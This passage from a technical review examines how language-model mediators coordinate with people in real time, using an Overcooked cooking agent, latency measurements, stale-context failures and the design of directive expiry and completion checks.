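Asking for help clearly improved the results, and the robot asked less often with conformal prediction than with the simpler rule. It still asked in almost every sorting trial. Ren and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

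In the kitchen experiment, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials, above the target, but completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee does not cover these failures because it assumes that the robot can execute whatever it chooses. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the surroundings correctly and that the person answers questions correctly.

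For an army, the most doubtful assumption is that new situations resemble the calibration examples. A new map, an unfamiliar player or an opponent who changes tactics could make it false, and the system could not detect this. The method also needs a short list of distinct options. A choice between bridges fits this format, but complete plans for 700 soldiers could differ in thousands of ways, and most players would struggle to compare even four of them.

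The target can also mislead the player, because it covers all instructions, including those the system asks about. If the system asks about half of them and the player's answers always lead to the right plan, an overall failure rate of 20% would mean that 40% of the plans it executed without asking were wrong. When the system doesn't ask, its plan may therefore be less reliable than the target suggests.

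One advantage of the method over a rewording test is that the correct option in each calibration example is what the player meant, even if the words were wrong. If players often confuse east and west and the model takes them literally, the calibration set will contain high scores. The threshold will then fall, and the system will ask more questions, even about clear orders, because the same threshold applies to every instruction.

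## A cooking partner, and how instructions go out of date

HIVE's player gives orders once, before the battle, but a player of the cooking game Overcooked may want something new every few seconds. The soup can also burn before a language model has answered. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that cooks with a person, who can type or speak to it during the game. Its mediator consists of two language models, a large one that works out what the person wants and a small one that picks the next task. A script moves the character, so the system contains no reinforcement learning, though Liu and colleagues propose a learned executor as future work.

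### Two language models and a script

The two players chop vegetables, cook them and serve the soups that appear on a list of orders. A game lasts 100 seconds, usually with three orders open at a time. Soup takes 15 seconds to cook, and if nobody takes it out, the pot catches fire 25 seconds later. Serving an order earns 15 or 20 points. Most orders expire after 60 seconds, which loses the players 5 points. The agent's character makes 2.5 moves a second, or 3.5 on the fastest map.

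The large model, GPT-3.5, works in two stages. When the person speaks, the first stage uses the new command, earlier commands and the state of the kitchen to write a concrete intention. For example, "Cook the first soup on the orders" might become "Cook Alice Soup". The second stage repeatedly checks whether the agent has carried out the intention and writes chat messages to the person.

The small model, a compressed version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chooses among 21 tasks, such as "chop lettuce" or "serve Bob Soup". It starts from the person's own words, without waiting for the large model, and switches to the written intention when that arrives. Like the kitchen robot's rule, its choice combines the language model's score for each task with a value, here written by hand, for how much the task helps the team. This value counts for less while a command is open and for more once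 the large model has marked the command as complete.

The script then finds a path and makes the moves. If a task becomes impossible halfway through, for instance because the soup has burned, the script reports a failure and the small model picks another task.

### Seconds and game steps

Liu and colleagues compared the full agent with three reduced versions. At about three moves a second, their delays translate into game steps as follows:

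| Agent | Time to choose a task after a command | Game steps | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.07 s | 3 | 0.08 s |
| Small model only | 2.30 s | 7 | 0.28 s |
| Large model only | 4.16 s | 12 | 0.61 s |
| No script, small model picks every move | – | – | 0.71 s |

When the agent uses only the large model, the person can make about twelve moves before it responds. When the small model works alone, it takes more than twice as long as it does in the full agent, because it also has to write the chat messages. Part of the full agent's speed therefore comes from dividing the work.

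The paper claims an order-of-magnitude advantage in time per move, but 0.08 against 0.28 seconds is a factor of 3.5. For the agents with a script, time per move is the wait for a task divided by the number of moves in it. The person still waits the full 1.07 seconds for the first move, which is based on their unprocessed words. Writing down the intention took 0.74 seconds on average and choosing a task took about one second, so a response to the interpreted command takes at least 1.7 seconds, or five steps. Liu and colleagues report that the first, faster choice usually matches what the person wanted.

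These models are now several generations old, but newer ones are not necessarily faster. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured response times in six types of video game:

| Model | Response time | Steps at three a second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol, medium reasoning | 18.97 s | 57 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 s | 23 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 s | 5 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 2 |

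The prompts differ from those in Overcooked, so this is only a rough comparison. GPT-6.1-sol is slow because it reasons before it answers, whereas Jev, which also controlled one of the simulated cars, only scores the options it is given. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six types of game. When the games kept running while the models responded, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone did not produce high scores, since even the best model in the comparison averaged only 16.62.

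### Quantities, hints and references

Liu and colleagues tested 30 commands of three kinds. Some specify a quantity, such as "Chop two onions." Others are hints, such as "Bob Soup is about to timeout!" The third kind refers to something else, either an earlier command ("One more please") or the list of orders ("Cook the second order now!"). Each agent tried every command five times and passed if it succeeded at least three times within 60 seconds. The table shows commands passed out of ten and the average time, with a failed command counted as 60 seconds:

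| Agent | Quantities | Hints | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 10, 13 s | 9, 17 s | 7, 28 s |
| Without the intention stage | 8, 22 s | 8, 22 s | 6, 41 s |
| Both stages in one call | 5, 35 s | 5, 37 s | 5, 44 s |
| Large model only | 4, 47 s | 6, 40 s | 7, 40 s |
| Small model only | 6, 40 s | 6, 33 s | 3, 50 s |
| No script | 0, 60 s | 0, 60 s | 0, 60 s |

On references, the large model alone passed as many commands as the full agent but took longer. The intention stage seems to help, though on references it made a difference of only one command in ten. The evidence for splitting the large model's work is stronger, because asking it to interpret, chat and check completion in a single call cut the number of commands passed from 26 to 15.

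The quality of the interpretation also mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the response time hardly changed, but the agent passed only 13 commands. They attribute the full agent's failures to its large model, which failed to identify any intention in "Why are we always short of tomatoes?" Most cooks would understand that question as a request to chop some.

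### Sixty volunteers

Sixty people, 15 on each of four maps, then played with three of the agents. After practice rounds, each person played one scored game with each agent:

| Map | Full agent | Small model only | Large model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 114 | 93 | 81 |
| Bottleneck | 130 | 104 | 102 |
| Partition | 100 | 58 | 33 |
| Quick | 117 | 71 | 61 |

The full agent's average is 42% higher than the small model's and 67% higher than the large model's. Its lead is largest on Partition, where a wall separates the players and neither can complete an order alone. Volunteers also preferred it overall.

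Because the large model was slow, only 27% of its soups matched an open order when served, compared with 85% for the small model and 100% for the full agent. Pots caught fire in 12% of the large model's games, 6% of the small model's and 3% of the full agent's. Those percentages don't fit 60 games per agent but would fit 4, 2 and 1 out of 34, so the difference may amount to only a few fires.

The scores don't isolate the effect of speed, because the large-model agent also lacked the hand-written task values. They reflect more than how well the agents followed instructions, since people could play without giving any, and at least one stayed silent for a whole game.

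### Three ways for context to go stale

The Overcooked tests contain three different failures that all involve outdated information.

*The world changes while the model computes its answer.* In the tests without volunteers, the large-model agent often let soup burn for this reason. Pan and colleagues give an example from the game Snake. Turning left was safe when the model received the snapshot, but its answer took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. By the time the turn took effect, the snake was one square further down and hit a deadly object. They call the time from observation to execution the *action age*. It can exceed the response time because a finished answer may have to wait until the game next accepts a move.

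In another test, a player asked for a particular soup at the start of the game, and the order for it appeared only once. The agent without the large model kept making that soup after it was no longer needed. In one of the printed games, it announced that Bob Soup was almost ready when Bob Soup had already been served and was no longer on the list. The agent had understood the command correctly, and a faster model would not have prevented the mistake.

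Liu and colleagues attribute this to the missing completion check. That is the most likely explanation, but removing the large model also removed the agent's intention stage. In addition, the weight on the hand-written values stayed at the low setting meant for open commands, so those values had less influence on what the agent cooked.

*The conversation history is lost or misapplied.* After "Chop 3 tomatoes", "one more" means a fourth chopped tomato. To understand this, the agent needs the earlier command, even after completing it. A completed command should therefore stop controlling the agent but stay in its memory.

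Memory alone is not enough. The small-model agent received the earlier commands and still passed only three of the ten reference commands, though it erased the record of its own actions whenever a new command arrived, which probably hurt its performance. The full agent also misapplied its history. After cooking David Soup, it took "Help me with that again" as a request for one Bob Soup and one Alice Soup.

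The mediator can misread some references if it uses the newest information. If a player says "Cook the second order now!" and the first order then expires, the remaining orders move up and a different soup may be second. The player meant the soup that was second when they spoke, so the mediator should identify it from a snapshot of the list at that moment, then check that the current list still includes it. Liu and colleagues fixed the orders for these tests, so their results don't show how the agent would handle a changing list.

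### When a directive is still usable

A simple rule covers the first two failures. Let L be the time from the snapshot until the directive takes effect, H the time for which it stays in force, and C the time from the snapshot until a fact it depends on changes. The directive fits the situation throughout if

L + H ≤ C

The longest safe holding time is C − L. If L is greater than C, the directive is already out of date when it arrives, and holding it for a shorter time won't help.

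Suppose a soup has been ready for 18 seconds when the mediator receives its snapshot. The pot will catch fire in 7 seconds, so C = 7. The directive is "plate the soup", and the character needs ten moves to fetch a plate and reach the pot, which takes 4 seconds at 2.5 moves a second, so H = 4. Any mediator that needs more than three seconds is therefore too slow. The full agent takes 1.07 + 4 = 5.07 seconds, which is in time. The large model alone takes 4.16 + 4 = 8.16 seconds, which is too late. With the newer models' response times, MiMo would succeed in 5.6 seconds, while DeepSeek's answer would come after the fire had started.

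The soup has a countdown, so C is known exactly, but many other facts change at random. If changes come at a constant average rate of one every C̄ seconds, the chance that nothing has changed after t seconds is e^(−t/C̄). A directive whose total age equals C̄ has only a 37% chance of still being right. For a 90% chance, L + H has to be about a tenth of C̄. If the human cook changes plans every 20 seconds on average, a directive that relies on the present plan keeps that 90% chance for about two seconds, and the full agent uses half of that time before its first move.

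C also depends on what the directive specifies. "Move left" requires that the other cook isn't standing there, which may be false a third of a second later, while "Make a Bob Soup" requires only that someone has ordered one, which can stay true for a minute. A slow mediator can therefore be useful if it gives directives like "Make a Bob Soup" and leaves the individual moves to the executor. The fixed cooldown in the wildfire system does not depend on C, so it is the same for fast and slow fires.

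### Slow and fast thinking in parallel

A fast component can keep the agent responsive when L is long. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three games, including a version of Overcooked. Each game applies a default move if the agent has not answered in time. The paper's system, AgileThinker, runs two language models at once. One reasons at length about a plan, while the other picks the next move from the latest observation and can read the first model's unfinished reasoning. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' small model receives the large model's interpretation only when it is complete.

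Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one by one. When each game step lasted 32,000 tokens, the planner alone scored 0.92 out of 1 and AgileThinker scored 0.90. When steps lasted 4,000 tokens, the planner's score fell to 0.05 because its plans were out of date, while AgileThinker scored 0.58. The fast model alone always acted on time, but its score dropped from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones.

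They repeated the comparison with a real clock. In Overcooked, the fast model scored 0.57, the planner 0.00 and AgileThinker 0.89, which supports combining the two kinds of thinking. However, each game step lasted six minutes, about a thousand times as long as in Liu and colleagues' game, so a person could not have cooked with this agent. The other cook was a script and gave no instructions.

The slow model can also work between games. Pan and colleagues let GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, try out alternatives in paused copies of the games, and write short instructions for Jev to follow next time. They kept only new instructions that raised Jev's score on separate validation tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with no added delay during play. The gain depended on practice in the games. In a one-round comparison, instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote from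 recorded failures alone left the score at 13.08, while instructions tested by both models raised it to 19.35. This method suits knowledge that stays true from game to game, such as when to release the jump button. It can't interpret a request that a player makes mid-game, and it needs an environment that can be paused and reset.

### Ending a directive

A *completion check* determines whether the agent has carried out the directive. In Liu and colleagues' agent, the large model does this in a stage that takes 1.88 seconds on average, so the agent may keep working on a finished job for five or six steps. For "chop 3 tomatoes", ordinary code could count the tomatoes at every step and react immediately. A language model is more useful when completion depends on interpretation, as with "help me catch up on the orders". "Keep us stocked with tomatoes" is never complete, so it needs some other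 way to end.

An *expiry condition* ends a directive for reasons other than success. If the human cook serves the Bob Soup first, the agent's task is unfinished but no longer has a purpose. A safer directive would be "Make one Bob Soup. Stop when anyone serves it, when the order disappears, or after 40 seconds." The time limit covers changes the designer didn't foresee.

The small-model agent had a limit of this kind, treating a command as fulfilled after nine tasks. Chopping, mixing and cooking for a two-vegetable soup takes four tasks, so the agent could make a second, unwanted soup before reaching the limit. A shorter limit would cut off longer commands, so no single limit suits every command. If a learned policy replaced the script, it would also need the remaining time as an input. Otherwise it could not tell when a directive was about to expire, and might start a long job with two seconds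 left.

### Updating in the middle of a thought

An *event-triggered update* gives the mediator new information when something relevant happens, instead of at fixed intervals. The script's failure report in Overcooked is a simple case. The update can also arrive while the model is still reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to play the video games Snake and Frogger, inserting new observations into its reasoning as the game progressed. The model could then continue reasoning or act.

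The table shows the share of the maximum reward in Snake as they added one change after another to the training. The columns give the number of tokens the model can generate before the game moves:

| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game does not wait | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
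| Time pressure increases gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Fresh observations made a large difference when the model had 200 tokens per step, but a small one at 100 or 50. With fewer tokens, they became useful only after the model had learned to think briefly by playing slow games first and then faster ones.

A fixed limit on thinking doesn't solve the problem. The models were tested on a Frogger task they had not trained on, with 50 tokens per step. The model trained in games that wait for its move lost every time because a car hit it before it acted. A model forced to act within 50 tokens was never late, but it lost 76% of its games through bad moves. Schneider and colleagues' full method won 69%. Its training requires control over the speed of the environment, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

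*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a similar way to interrupt models that have had no special training. The system closes the current stretch of reasoning, adds the new information as a message, and lets the model continue with its earlier thoughts still visible. It can also start reasoning while a person is speaking and interrupt itself as more words arrive. In a small test on slow hardware, this listening mode increased the time to the first response. Interruptions can cause delays, and in Overcooked something changes with almost every move, so a mediator there should be interrupted only when a fact its directive depends on changes, such as when an order expires or a pot is about to burn.

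### Learning when to think and which advice applies

Designers set most of these rules by hand, but an agent can learn some of them. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a gate, to decide how long a planner should run. In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris, the gate uses the state of the game and the planner's estimate of the situation to choose between acting at once and planning for up to four frames while a fast policy controls the character. The gate learns through PPO, and the planner stays unchanged. Training needs no separate penalty for thinking, because a delay at the wrong moment already lowers the score. The gate outperformed fixed planning times across these three games and timed versions of the board games Hex and Go.

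The planner here is a tree search, which simulates possible moves and their consequences, not a language model. A similar gate could decide when to call a mediator, but this would be harder because a language model's response time varies, whereas the search runs for a known number of frames. In Overcooked, the small-model agent's delay averaged 2.30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.81. The search also simulates the moves the character will make before the search finishes, so it plans for the situation at that time. A language model would need a prediction of that situation in its context snapshot.

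*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) trained an agent to choose which piece of advice applies at the moment. The agent was tested in a grid game with monsters and useful items, where a document explains how to win. The document changes from game to game, so the agent has to use the text instead of memorising a solution. One policy, the selector, compares each sentence in the document with the current state and picks the one to use. A second policy, trained with PPO, receives that sentence and chooses the moves for the next ten steps. The two policies learn together.

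The table compares win rates with those of Reader, an earlier system that uses the whole document at once, and of a planner with access to the game's own simulator:

| Setting | Select-to-Act | Reader | Planner with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, simple language | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One monster, natural language, shuffled sentences | 79% | 63% | 97% |
| Two monsters, simple language | 60% | 50% | 83% |
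| Two monsters, natural language, shuffled sentences | 29% | 24% | 83% |

The 16-point lead in the second row is uncertain, because the five runs of each system varied by 15 to 18 points. The lead in the last row is smaller but more consistent, though the agent lost more than two thirds of those games.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how long the agent keeps a sentence. In the hardest setting, holding times between 5 and 20 steps worked about equally well, and 40 steps was slightly worse. Choosing again at every step was clearly worse and less reliable. Latency can't explain this, since the game waits for the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing guidance too often makes the agent's decisions unstable. If so, an agent can hold a directive too briefly as well as too long, even when updating it causes no delay.

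The selector determines which instruction the agent follows, but not for how long. If the agent takes three steps to pick up the item it was told to fetch, it keeps that instruction for seven more.
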